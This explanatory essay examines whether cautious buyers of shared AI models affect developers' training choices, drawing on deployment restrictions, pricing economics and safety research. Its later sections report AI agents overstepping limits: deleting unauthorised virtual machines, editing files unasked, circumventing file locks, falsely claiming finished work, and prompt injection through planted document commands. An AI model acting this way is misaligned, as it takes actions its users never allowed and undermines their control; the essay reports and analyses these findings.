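# One AI model for every customer: can cautious buyers influence what developers train?

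## How one model is sold to many kinds of customer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or commands. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model. Training is expensive, so the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), train a few general ones and sell each to buyers in very different trades. A *shared model* is one set of trained weights that a developer uses to serve many kinds of customer.

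GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is typical. OpenAI put it into ChatGPT, its programming product Codex and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The early users OpenAI quotes had tried it on contracts, financial models, slide decks and some 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association websites. Anthropic's customers are just as mixed. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), more than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 30, 2026. That group included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

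Suppose a bank and a software firm buy the same model. The bank lets it read and summarise loan files, and forbids everything else. The software firm lets it edit code and run programs overnight, and checks the result in the morning. The bank is a *cautious buyer*, a customer that limits or forbids autonomous action by the AI it buys. The software firm has a *demanding use*, one that needs the most capability or autonomy the model can offer.

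### What training does

Training has two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and code. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The algorithm reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much of the reasoning in its sources. A pretrained model is not yet a useful assistant, because it continues whatever text it receives and may answer a question with more questions.

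*Post-training* turns the model into something customers can use. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and adjusts its weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the developer also gives the model practice tasks, scores its attempts, and makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. For example, the model might try to repair a faulty program, with automatic tests checking the repair. Developers can reward restraint in the same way, such as by giving higher scores to attempts in which the model asks before deleting a file.

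A *training target* is a skill or behaviour that a developer deliberately trains for, through data, practice tasks or rewards. Models also pick up skills that nobody aimed for, so having a skill does not prove that the developer wanted it. Developers sometimes announce their targets, as OpenAI did when it wrote that it had put "a particular focus" on GPT-5.4's ability to create and edit spreadsheets, presentations and documents. On a test of spreadsheet work at the level of a junior investment-banking analyst, GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% on average, up from 68.4% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement which data or rewards produced the gain. The test is also OpenAI's own, so the scores are better evidence of what the company wanted than of how good the spreadsheets are.

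Every customer gets the result of all the targets together. Skills are usually not stored in separate parts of the weights that the developer could leave out of the bank's copy. To sell the bank a model that cannot program, the developer would have to train one, either from scratch or from existing weights. That model would be a *variant*, a version with its own weights.

### Restrictions on a deployed model

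A *deployment restriction* is a limit that applies when someone uses the model, without changing its weights. Every request starts from the same weights, but the material sent with it can vary, as can the software that controls what reaches the model and what happens to its output. A customer can often change or undo such a limit in minutes, whereas changing the weights takes further training.

Six layers of restriction are in common use, and control over them passes gradually from the developer to the customer.

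The developer controls the outermost layer. It uses a *classifier*, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. The bank and the software firm both send their work through it, and neither can switch it off. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, so it monitored use for signs of hacking and blocked some of the riskier requests. The screening varied somewhat between customers. OpenAI kept request-by-request blocking for certain customers with zero data retention, meaning it does not store what they send, and it warned that the classifiers would sometimes stop harmless work. A bank may well insist on zero retention for client files. The software firm is more likely to have requests blocked, because a request to find a security hole in its own code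 looks much like a request to find one in someone else's.

*Access tiers* are levels of permission to use a model. The developer defines them and decides who qualifies, and customers can only apply. OpenAI lists trusted access controls among the safeguards for GPT-5.4. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus describes trusted access programs and guardrails against misuse. The bank has no reason to leave the ordinary tier, but the software firm might apply for one that blocks fewer requests if it has a security team. Different tiers can use the same model, since a developer can sell one set of weights under two names with different safeguards.

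The customer writes the instructions, which its software places as ordinary text ahead of each request. OpenAI calls these "developer messages". The bank might tell the model to summarise loan files, cite the page for every figure and decline anything else. The firm might tell it to keep working until all the tests pass. OpenAI also lets customers set their own policies for when the model must ask for confirmation. Instructions are easy to write, but they are the weakest of the limits because they work only as far as the model follows them. A loan applicant could hide a command in a document, and the model might obey it.

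A careful bank therefore relies more on the tools and credentials it gives the model. A language model cannot open a file or click a button by itself. It writes a request for an action in a fixed format, and other software carries out the action. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes how this works for *computer use*, in which a model operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. The customer's program sends the model a request containing the tool, the user's goal and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The program performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

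The customer can impose a limit at each step in that cycle. It can leave out the tool or exclude specific actions, such as dragging and dropping. It can also decide how long the cycle runs. Google's sample program stops after ten rounds, and a customer that wanted hours of work would set a higher limit. The bank's program offers the model one tool, which opens a document, while the firm's program offers tools for editing files, running programs and searching the web.

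Credentials are the passwords, keys and account permissions that let a tool use other systems, and the customer's own technical staff issue them. The bank gives its tool a read-only account. If a planted sentence caused the model to write a command to alter a loan record, the database would reject the command regardless of how the developer had trained the model. The firm gives its tool permission to change the code and a machine to run it on.

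Many employees use the developer's ready-made apps instead. The customer's administrator decides what staff may use in these apps, within the settings the developer provides. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, individuals on its paid Plus and Pro plans got the model in ChatGPT at once, while organisations on Enterprise and Edu plans could turn on early access through their administrator settings. The bank's administrator might leave it off until the compliance department had finished its tests, while the firm's might turn it on the same day.

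The last layer is a person who must approve an action before it goes ahead. The customer mostly chooses which actions need approval, though the developer can impose some requirements. In Google's computer-use service, an internal safety system checks each proposed action and may mark it as needing confirmation. The documentation's examples include accepting a website's cookies and solving a CAPTCHA. The customer's program must then ask the user, and Google's terms of service forbid customers from bypassing this step. Approval matters little to the bank, whose tool can only read. The software firm removes as many approval requirements as it can, because a model that needs approval overnight stops working until someone is awake to give it.

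The two deployments share the same weights, the developer's classifiers and perhaps the access tier. They differ in instructions, tools, credentials, administrator settings and approvals. The bank's model could edit and run code the same day if the bank supplied the tools, permissions and a new instruction, with no further training by the developer. The speed of the service and the length of the model's reasoning can also vary without a change to the weights. OpenAI describes its fast mode for GPT-5.4 in Codex, which runs up to 1.5 times faster, as "the same model and the same intelligence".

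### One training bill, many customers

A developer pays to train a model before selling access to it, and the training cost is the same however many customers sign up. Serving costs grow with use, because every request takes chip time and electricity. Training and serving both use compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) defines as the specialised chips, data centres and power needed to train models and run them for customers.

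Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, includes recent figures on its spending and revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about two and a half times the cost of serving customers. Revenue over the same six months was $16.29 billion, which left about 85 cents of every dollar after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

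These totals are for a whole company, not for one model or one more customer. The larger sum includes research and internal use as well as training models for sale. Training is a one-time cost only for a given model, since the developer goes on to train successors. Another customer also costs somewhat more than the serving bill alone. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool for all purposes and, as Tom's Hardware notes, reports that demand has consistently exceeded supply, so a chip processing the bank's loan files can't be used to train the next model or serve another customer.

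Customers pay mostly by use. GPT-5.4's standard list price at release was $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, for both the bank and the software firm. At those rates, the bank would pay about 14 cents for the model to read a 50,000-token loan file and write a 1,000-token summary. Before any discount for input the model had already processed, the software firm would pay $57.50 if its overnight session read 20 million tokens and wrote half a million. Financial Express reports that Anthropic also expects payment by use to bring in most of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

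This cost structure gives a developer good reason to serve the bank with the model it already has. The developer would have to train and test a variant for banks before earning anything from it, whereas using the shared model for the bank's work costs little more than the tokens.

A buyer like this bank may have no influence on what the developer trains, because it switches off what it does not want while customers like the software firm keep paying for it. Or it may have some influence, because developers do train variants for particular kinds of buyer, and caution can also affect how they train the shared model.

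## The case that cautious buyers cannot set training targets

*Decoupling* is the claim that cautious buyers' restrictions do not change what developers train. On this view, a bank that forbids its model to act affects only how the bank deploys it. The developer decides what to train by adding up what each capability will earn or save, and the bank's prohibition does not change that total.

### The argument in five premises

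1. A developer pays to train a capability once, and the cost does not depend on how many customers use it.
2. The developer or a customer can switch the capability off for that customer and leave it on for everyone else.
3. A customer that switches the capability off loses nothing by its presence in the weights.
4. Customers with demanding uses, together with the developer's own staff, get enough out of the capability to cover the cost of training it.
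5. A separate model without the capability would cost more than it would add in revenue from cautious buyers.

If all five hold, the developer trains the capability into the shared model and sells that model to everyone. It would do the same even if the cautious buyers were stricter or there were more of them.

*Costless switch-off* is the assumption that an unwanted capability places no burden on its buyer. It is a form of what economists call "free disposal", the idea that people can throw away things they don't want at no cost. This is the easiest of the five assumptions to dispute, because a dormant capability may still bring its buyer security risks or extra testing. The strongest version of the argument sets those burdens aside.

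Costless switch-off is what turns a refusal into an absence of demand. Let *v* be the amount a customer would add to its payments because the model has the capability, with a negative *v* for a customer that would pay less. If every copy of the model had the capability permanently active, the developer would train it only when the sum of all the *v*'s exceeded the training cost *C*. With a switch, a customer whose *v* is negative turns the capability off and pays what it would have paid without it. Its *v* becomes zero, and the test becomes

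sum of max(*v*, 0) > *C*.

A bank that mildly dislikes autonomous action and a bank that dreads it both add zero to this sum. Neither can offset a customer that wants the capability, as it could if it had a vote. The customers that want it can also be a small minority, because the sum depends on how much they would pay in total. A hundred firms that would each pay $10 million more would cover a $1 billion training cost even if 10,000 others paid nothing extra.

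Cautious buyers still have some influence under this argument. A bank that pays for accurate reading of loan files gives the developer a reason to train for it. The bank may also get better settings or a lower price. But if the premises hold, it cannot stop the developer from training for something that other customers want.

The five premises are a reconstruction of the argument. Economists have worked out several parts of it separately, mostly for hardware and ordinary software, and applying them to cautious buyers of AI extends that work.

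### The sum for one capability

Suppose an AI laboratory is deciding whether to train its next model to finish long programming jobs without supervision. The figures here are invented, cover the model's whole life and exclude the cost of serving it. Training this capability would cost $1.0 billion. Software firms would pay $0.9 billion more for a model that had it, and its use by the laboratory's own engineers would be worth $0.3 billion. Banks would switch the capability off and pay the same as before. The total benefit is $1.2 billion, so the laboratory trains the capability and gains $0.2 billion.

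Without the switch, banks would have to accept a model that might act on its own. If they paid $0.3 billion less for it as a result, the total would fall to $0.9 billion and the laboratory would leave the capability out, so in this example the laboratory trains it only because the switch exists.

The laboratory's own use of the model also affects the decision. Software firms would cover only $0.9 billion of the $1.0 billion cost, so a laboratory that considered only customers would not go ahead. The example doesn't show how much real companies earn from demanding uses or gain from using their own models, which are empirical questions.

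The laboratory could also offer the banks a separate model that had never learned to work unsupervised. That model would cost $0.5 billion to train, test and run, and banks would pay $0.1 billion more for it than for the shared model with the capability switched off. Only the extra $0.1 billion counts as new revenue, because the banks would stop paying for the shared model. The laboratory would therefore lose $0.4 billion, so it does not build the separate model. If the capability can be switched off at no cost, banks would not pay more just for a model that never learned it. The extra money has to come from something else about a dedicated product, such as thorough testing on loan files.

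If there were five times as many banks, a separate model would break even, and with more than that the laboratory would build one trained to suit them. The shared model would still keep its capability, because the software firms and the laboratory's engineers would want it as much as before. Cautious buyers therefore have no model of their own because a separate one is expensive, and they cannot change the shared model because the capability can be switched off at no cost.

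### Disabling part of a product

Manufacturers disabled features for some of their customers long before anyone sold language models. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper version of its laser printer that was fifty percent slower. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) recounts that PC Magazine found the two printers identical except for a few extra chips, which IBM had added to slow the cheaper one down. A year later Intel released the 486SX, a version of its 486DX processor with the floating-point unit disabled. That unit speeds up arithmetic with fractions and very large numbers, which engineers' design software used heavily but word processors hardly needed.

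Deneckere and McAfee (1996) explained in *Damaged Goods* that a company may spend money to make its product worse so that it can charge different customers different prices (*price discrimination*). They added that this can be a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses.

Suppose a bank would pay $10,000 a year for a model, whether or not it can act, because the bank only wants it to read. A software firm would pay $30,000 for the full model and $12,000 for a read-only version. If the developer sells only the full model, it earns the most by charging $30,000 and selling to the software firm alone, since a price of $10,000 would bring in only $20,000 from both. If it also offers a read-only version at $10,000, it can charge $28,000 for the full one. The software firm gains nothing by switching to the read-only version, because either version is worth $2,000 more to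 it than the price. The developer's revenue rises from $30,000 to $38,000, the software firm saves $2,000, and the bank gets a model it would otherwise have gone without.

The gain depends on the two customers differing in the right way. If the read-only version were worth 40% of the full one to both, the bank would pay $4,000 for it. The developer could then charge the software firm no more than $22,000, because at a higher price the firm would take the cheap version. Total revenue would be $26,000, which is less than the $30,000 from selling only the full model. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, proved the general rule. Let *v* be what a customer would pay for the full product, *λ(v)* what the same customer would pay for the disabled one, and *c* the cost of supplying either. Selling both pays when

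(*λ(v)* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)

falls as *v* rises, measured around the price the seller would charge if it sold only the full product. In words, the disabled version has to lose proportionately more of its value for the customers who are keenest on the full one. A read-only model passes this test easily, because the bank loses almost nothing and the software firm loses most of what it came for.

McAfee also describes a DVD player that resembles a deployed AI model more than the printer does. Sharp's DV740U could play European discs, but Sharp hid the necessary button under the remote control's plastic cover. Owners found they could reach the button by cutting a hole in the cover. Every player had the capability, and the remote restricted its use. Similarly, a bank's copy of a model keeps all its weights but gets only a tool for opening documents.

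These cases support the claims that a company can develop one product, restrict it cheaply for some customers, and profit from doing so. They fit AI less well in who wants the restriction. IBM slowed its cheaper printer so that customers who needed speed would not buy it, though its buyers would presumably have been happy with a faster one. The bank itself restricts the model because it does not want a machine changing its records.

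IBM also charged less for the slower printer, whereas the bank gets no discount on GPT-5.4's list price for doing less with the model. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, finds that the most profitable contracts for a company selling access to such models are budgets that customers commit to in advance and then divide among types of token as they like. Under prices like these, the bank's caution means that it spends little. At GPT-5.4's list prices, the software firm's one overnight session brought in about as much revenue as 410 of the bank's loan files. A developer guided by revenue therefore has far more reason to improve long unsupervised work than a count of its customers would suggest.

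### Which buyers determine the best version

Damaged-goods theory usually starts with a finished product. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models how good a product the seller chooses to make, which is closer to the question about training. In the model, a monopolist chooses a top quality *q* and pays a development cost *c(q)* once. It can then copy the product and degrade the copies for free. A buyer with taste *θ* between 0 and 1 gets a benefit of *g(q)* + *θq* from quality *q*, where *g(q)* is the same for every buyer.

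The seller gives the full version to every buyer whose taste is above some cutoff *b*, and degraded versions to the rest. It keeps raising the top quality until

(1 − *F(b)*) × (*g′(q)* + *b*) = *c′(q)*.

*F(b)* is the share of buyers below the cutoff, so the first bracket is the share that gets the full version. The second is what the least keen of those buyers would pay for a slight improvement in the product, and the right-hand side is the cost of making that improvement. Buyers of degraded versions add nothing to the gain because their quality and price stay the same. This is the closest the economics comes to the decoupling argument, because only customers who use the full product pay for its improvement.

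The functions behind Dall’Ara and Sartori's graphs (tastes spread evenly from 0 to 1, *g(q)* = √*q* and *c(q)* = *q*²/2) give a numerical example of this. With these functions, the seller chooses a top quality of about 0.65 and sells degraded versions to the 19% of buyers with the weakest taste for quality. If it cannot sell degraded versions, it has to offer everybody one quality at one price, and the top quality drops to 0.63. The ability to disable features therefore protects investment in the best version from less enthusiastic buyers, but only slightly in this example. Both top qualities are well below 1.0, the quality that would give buyers and seller together the most benefit, because the seller cannot charge its keenest customers everything the product is worth to them.

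Competition changes the result. When several sellers choose quality first and price afterwards, the price of anything that a second seller can also supply falls to zero, and only the seller with the best product earns anything. If more than one seller invests, the best product is always worse than a monopolist's. An AI company with close rivals might therefore train less than the five premises suggest, for reasons unrelated to cautious buyers. However, this argument depends heavily on the assumption that copies are free, whereas serving a model costs money, and AI companies with similar models do charge for them.

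The keenest customers are not always the influential ones. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, pointed out that prices carry no information about how much inframarginal consumers value quality. Inframarginal consumers would still buy if the price rose a little, whereas marginal consumers are only just willing to buy.

Suppose ten customers each pay $100 a month for a service. Nine of them would pay up to $103, and the tenth would leave if the price rose at all. An improvement worth $7 a month to each of the nine and nothing to the tenth creates $63 of value, but the company earns nothing from it. Any price increase would lose the tenth customer, and the other nine would pay at most $110 each, or $990 in total, which is less than the current $1,000. An improvement worth $2 a month to the tenth customer and nothing to the others would let the company charge everyone $102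 and earn $20 more a month.

Spence's reasoning supports decoupling if the cautious bank is one of the nine customers who would buy the model anyway, because its dislike of a new capability then has no effect on revenue. It counts against decoupling if the bank is the tenth customer, as it could well be if it is still deciding whether to use AI at all. A company with one product and one price would then take particular care to please the bank. Those who favor decoupling can reply that a switch will please the bank just as well and cost far less than different training. Access tiers and negotiated contracts also reduce the marginal customer's influence on the product, because the company no longer has to offer everyone the same terms.

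### A general producer and its specialists

Many companies that buy AI models build products with them, and they may negotiate with the developer over how to share the revenue. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes this as a game between a generalist, which makes a general-purpose model, and specialists, which adapt it to particular trades. The players first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then pays to bring the model to some level of performance, and each specialist may pay to raise it further in its own field. In the paper's illustration, the two sides agree to give the generalist 80%. The generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. They earn revenue of 25, of which the generalist takes 20 and the specialist 5.

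Laufer and colleagues show that every specialist is one of three types. *Contributors* invest in adapting the model because a little more performance would earn them more than it costs. *Free-riders* sell the model unchanged because it is already profitable and not worth improving. *Abstainers* stay out because the model would not be profitable in their field.

The bank looks most like a free-rider, since it takes the model as it is and adds a page of instructions. Free-riders nevertheless affect the generalist's investment. Suppose that each specialist's revenue equals its performance level, that adaptation costs depend only on how far the specialist raises performance, and that reaching a general level *α₀* costs the generalist *c₀α₀²*. Its best choice is then

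*α₀* = (*δ₁* + *δ₂* + … + *δₙ*) / 2*c₀*,

where each *δ* is the share of revenue that one specialist hands over. With *c₀* = 0.01 and three specialists that each hand over half, the generalist aims for a performance of 75. If one of them abstains, it aims for 50. A free-rider's share counts in full, because its revenue also rises with the quality of the general model.

Buyers have more power than the decoupling argument allows, because specialists can threaten to leave. Laufer and colleagues find that this threat gets specialists a share of the revenue even when the two sides' costs are very different. If there were only one specialist and it left, the model would not be made at all.

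The game measures performance as a single number, though, and everyone wants it to be higher. To represent the bank, the game would need at least two numbers, such as one for reading and one for acting without supervision, with the bank's revenue depending on reading alone. If the bank then left, the generalist would have less reason to invest in reading, which the bank wants, but as much reason as before to invest in unsupervised action, unless training for one also improved the other.

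McAfee, and Dall'Ara and Sartori, make a similar assumption. In their models, every buyer values the full product at least as much as the reduced one, so nobody would pay to have less of it. Counting a cautious buyer's refusal as zero extends their results, and is only as reliable as the assumption that buyers can switch off what they refuse at no cost.

### Why one model is cheaper to serve than two

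A separate model for banks would also be expensive to run. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Developers therefore use *batching*, in which the chips read the weights once and apply them to many customers' requests at the same time.

Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a group of chips can read 25,000 gigabytes a second. Reading all the weights takes 20 milliseconds, so a single request gets 50 tokens a second. If the chips handle 100 requests together, they can produce close to 5,000 tokens a second in total. The benefit tapers off once the calculations take longer than reading the weights, or once the chips run out of memory for the requests' text.

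The bank's requests can share a batch with the software firm's only if both use the same weights. If a variant for banks received ten requests at a time while the shared model received a hundred, each token from the variant would take about ten times as much chip time. The variant would also occupy its own 500 gigabytes of memory on every group of chips that ran it, even when no bank was sending requests.

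Shared capacity helps with busy periods too. Say banks need 100 machines by day and 20 at night, while software firms need 60 by day and 100 at night. One pool of 160 machines can serve them all. Two separate pools would need 100 machines each, because each has to cover its own busiest hours.

A developer that sells a variant also has to maintain it. It has to test every model it sells, adjust its classifiers to each one, write documentation and answer customers' complaints. When it improves the shared model, it has to repeat the training for the variant and check that nothing else has changed. McAfee makes the same point about software, where economies of scale in maintenance and support can make two editions more expensive to offer than the premium edition alone.

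These costs matter most for a full-size variant with few users. A variant with enough traffic to fill its own batches costs about as much per token as the shared model. A large government department might have that much traffic, but a group of cautious regional banks probably would not. A smaller variant can be cheaper because the chips have fewer weights to read. Developers can also store some variants as small sets of adjustments to the shared weights and run several of them on the same machines.

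### Three predictions

If decoupling is right, developers should merge separately trained variants back into the shared model. A developer may train a variant first to work on a new skill without disturbing its main product. Once the training works, keeping the variant separate means paying to test and serve two models, and customers that don't want the new skill can switch it off in the shared one. If a variant stayed separate for years, although the shared model could do the same work at a similar price, that would be evidence against decoupling. A merger is only moderate evidence for it, since developers also combine skills because training in one can improve another.

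The variants that survive should be more permissive or cheaper than the shared model, not more limited. A developer can switch off capabilities for a customer that wants fewer of them, but a switch can't make the underlying model refuse less or make it smaller. Customers that want either of those changes therefore give the developer a reason to train a variant. The clearest counterexample would be a full-price model that a developer deliberately trained to do less and that customers bought for that reason.

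If cautious buyers cannot set training targets, developers should also respond to complaints that a model acts too freely by adding controls, such as administrator settings, approval steps and narrower permissions. They would still train the model to act by itself. This is the hardest of the predictions to check because companies announce new settings but say little about their training data and rewards. A new control may therefore come with a change in training that outsiders cannot see. The best evidence against the prediction would be a developer that changed how it trained the shared model and said it did so because cautious customers demanded it.

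## The case that caution reaches the shared model anyway

The decoupling argument assumes that buyers lose nothing when a model has a capability they don't want, as long as they can switch it off. If a bank does lose something by buying a model that can work unsupervised, even with that ability switched off, its dislike counts against the capability when the developer decides what to train.

Buyers' caution could affect the shared model in four ways. Training for autonomy may change how the model behaves for customers who want none. A written restriction works only if the developer has trained the model to obey it. Effort spent on one group of customers may leave the model worse for another. And buyers who don't trust the setting that turns autonomy off may leave or delay buying.

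A developer that responds to buyers' caution can change training in one of two ways. It can *add a target* by training the model to do something more, such as asking before it deletes a file, or *remove a target* by no longer training a capability, such as long unsupervised work. A bank that gets a target added has changed the shared model, which would be impossible if decoupling held, but the capability it disliked is still in the weights.

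### Overreach as a side effect of training

Developers train a model to work autonomously by rewarding it for finishing long tasks. When it meets an obstacle, such as a missing file or an unclear instruction, an attempt that gets past it usually scores higher than one that stops to ask. The model may learn to keep going in general, even for a customer who wanted it to stop. Researchers call this *overeagerness*, meaning that the model does more than the user asked for while pursuing the user's own goal.

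Two developers have reported it in their own products. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company's announcement of its largest model, lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation and attributes it to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. Moonshot advises customers who need firm boundaries to write more explicit constraints into the model's instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model of July 2026, with GPT-5.5. OpenAI cut off its own staff's coding sessions partway and had both models continue from the same point. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though the rate stayed low. In one case from internal use, a staff member had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking. OpenAI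 suspects that Sol's greater persistence is part of the cause.

Both companies were explaining a finished model, but isolating the effect of training requires testing the same model before and after it. Hahm, Min and colleagues did this in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), training five models further on harmless examples of web browsing or programming. After the training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 22% of ordinary web tasks, up from 2%, and 62% of harmful ones, up from 24%. Its refusals fell from 32% to 8%. All five models completed more harmful tasks, and most refused less. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a similar result for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Training on harmless tool use raised the rate at which it leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. Tests for scheming found none before or after, so the change was narrow.

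These experiments used small or older models and mostly measured willingness to carry out harmful requests, which is a different fault from doing too much. But they do show that training models to take actions can weaken their restraint when the training doesn't also teach restraint.

The bank's main concern is what the model does when nobody has asked it to act. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested this with 100 real coding sessions. A second AI system continued each session as the user, asking only questions, such as why some code was slow, and simulated the results of any commands. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, in 6. When a person checked ten of the verdicts, three concerned only edits to comments or documentation. Changes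 to working code may therefore be only a little over half as common as those figures suggest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same habit during training. In an automated review of about 1.5 million practice episodes, the model often added fixes, tests and files that the user had not requested. In one episode, the user asked only how a feature worked. The model noticed a bug, considered offering to fix it, and then fixed it anyway. The episode earned no reward, so scoring alone does not explain the habit in that case.

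A defender of decoupling can point out that all these models had tools for changing things. The bank's model has only a tool for opening documents, so the worst it could do if overeager is open too many. When OpenAI repeated its comparison on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it saw no similar rise in bad behaviour, and false claims of finished work fell by about 30%. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it had full access to the computer and no sandbox, which normally limits what a program can reach. OpenAI responded partly by steering users towards safer permission settings.

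Permissions are enough for a bank that only wants the model to read records. They are less adequate for a bank that wants the model to update customers' addresses but never their credit limits, because that bank has to give the model a tool that can write. Permissions can protect the credit limits, but they cannot stop the model from changing an address when a clerk has only asked whether it is out of date, so the bank also needs a model trained not to go beyond what it is asked to do.

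Developers train models for restraint. OpenAI relied on extra cautionary instructions to keep earlier models from overwriting a user's work. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this, aiming to improve autonomy without those instructions. In Anthropic's tests, reckless use of tools fell significantly from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, although the new model ignored explicit constraints about as often as the old one.

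So developers respond to overreach by adding a training target. Cautious buyers are only partly responsible for this, since a software firm that leaves a model running overnight also wants its files intact. Neither company has stopped training on long tasks in response.

### Restrictions that work only if the model obeys

The bank's rule, "summarise loan files and do nothing else", and any command hidden in a loan file both reach the model as text. Pretraining doesn't teach a model which one to follow.

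*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compares this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, which gives each program full control of the machine. Operating systems solved the problem by giving programs different levels of privilege. The paper similarly proposes training language models to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. According to The Decoder, that early version used GPT-3.5 Turbo, had three levels of priority and relied on other language models to judge the answers.

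OpenAI now ranks four sources of instructions, which OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives in this order:

system > developer > user > tool.

System messages can contain OpenAI's own safety policies. The bank's rule counts as a developer message, even though the bank is a customer. The loan file arrives through a tool and ranks last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher one.

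The training turns such conflicts into practice tasks. A higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", and a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model break it. A short Python program scores the model's answer for reinforcement learning by checking it against the higher-ranked rule.

The tasks are deliberately simple. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the method, gives three reasons why this kind of obedience is hard to train. A model may rank the instructions correctly but fail because one was too difficult to follow. Some conflicts are so subtle that a judge could score them wrongly. And a model can learn to refuse everything, which breaks no rules but is unhelpful. A yes-or-no rule avoids the first two problems, and varied tasks keep any one shortcut from scoring well on all of them.

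OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5 Mini. The model's score for siding with the developer against the user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, meaning it failed about 70% less often. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. Later, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow customers' own confirmation policies during computer use. Other researchers want more levels of priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five, including one for each user's settings. The model has to resolve conflicts correctly in all ten pairs of levels.

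The effect of a written limit varies from model to model. Lim and Neo also ran sessions in which the model needed to edit a file that someone had locked. With no rule about locked files, each of the three models tried to get around the lock in at least 87 of 100 sessions. After the researchers gave all three the same explicit rule against it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions.

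*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports on four coding products and 500 harmless tasks, each with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by 12 to 17 percentage points. Customers' instructions therefore reduce such actions considerably, and they have this effect because of earlier training.

Customers' caution is not completely separate from how developers train the shared model. Customers want to restrict their copies, and instructions are one of the main ways to do it, so developers train the shared model to make those instructions effective.

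The defender can concede this without weakening the argument much, because obedience is useful to everybody. The software firm's agent reads web pages that may contain planted commands, and OpenAI needs the model to put its own safety policies above a user's wishes. Both would want the training even if no bank had ever bought a model. More importantly, training for obedience brings the switch closer to having no drawbacks. The more reliably a model follows "do nothing else", the less a bank has to fear from its other abilities, and the easier it becomes to sell the bank a highly autonomous model. This kind of influence adds a training target and makes developers less likely to remove another.

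### Effort that goes to other customers

A developer has a limited number of researchers and chips, so work on one skill leaves fewer for others. In January 2026, somebody at a town hall for software developers asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2 wrote "unwieldy" prose. TechRadar and Futurism's *Regression to Mean* both quote his answer: "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort for that version into reasoning, coding and engineering.

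The remark is well attested, but it is one executive's explanation, and it does not show how much the writing suffered or which training decision caused the decline. Customers cannot reverse the loss it describes by changing settings. A bank that uses the model to draft letters can disable its ability to run code, but no setting will make the model write better than OpenAI trained it to.

The developer's sum needs another term for this. Let *d* be what a customer stops paying because training for the capability has left something else worse. With *v* still the extra that the customer would pay for the capability, and *C* the training cost, the developer trains it only if

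sum of (max(*v*, 0) − *d*) > *C*.

The switch does not reduce *d*. In the invented example, the capability cost $1.0 billion and brought in $1.2 billion, so the laboratory would drop it if worse writing reduced sales by more than $0.2 billion.

Competition for staff and chips is one source of *d*. Another is interference inside the weights, where an adjustment that improves one behaviour damages another. The obedience training for GPT-5 Mini may be a small example. The model's science and mathematics scores held steady, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The harm ran in the opposite direction here, since training that helps cautious buyers left the model slightly less pleasant for people who just wanted to chat.

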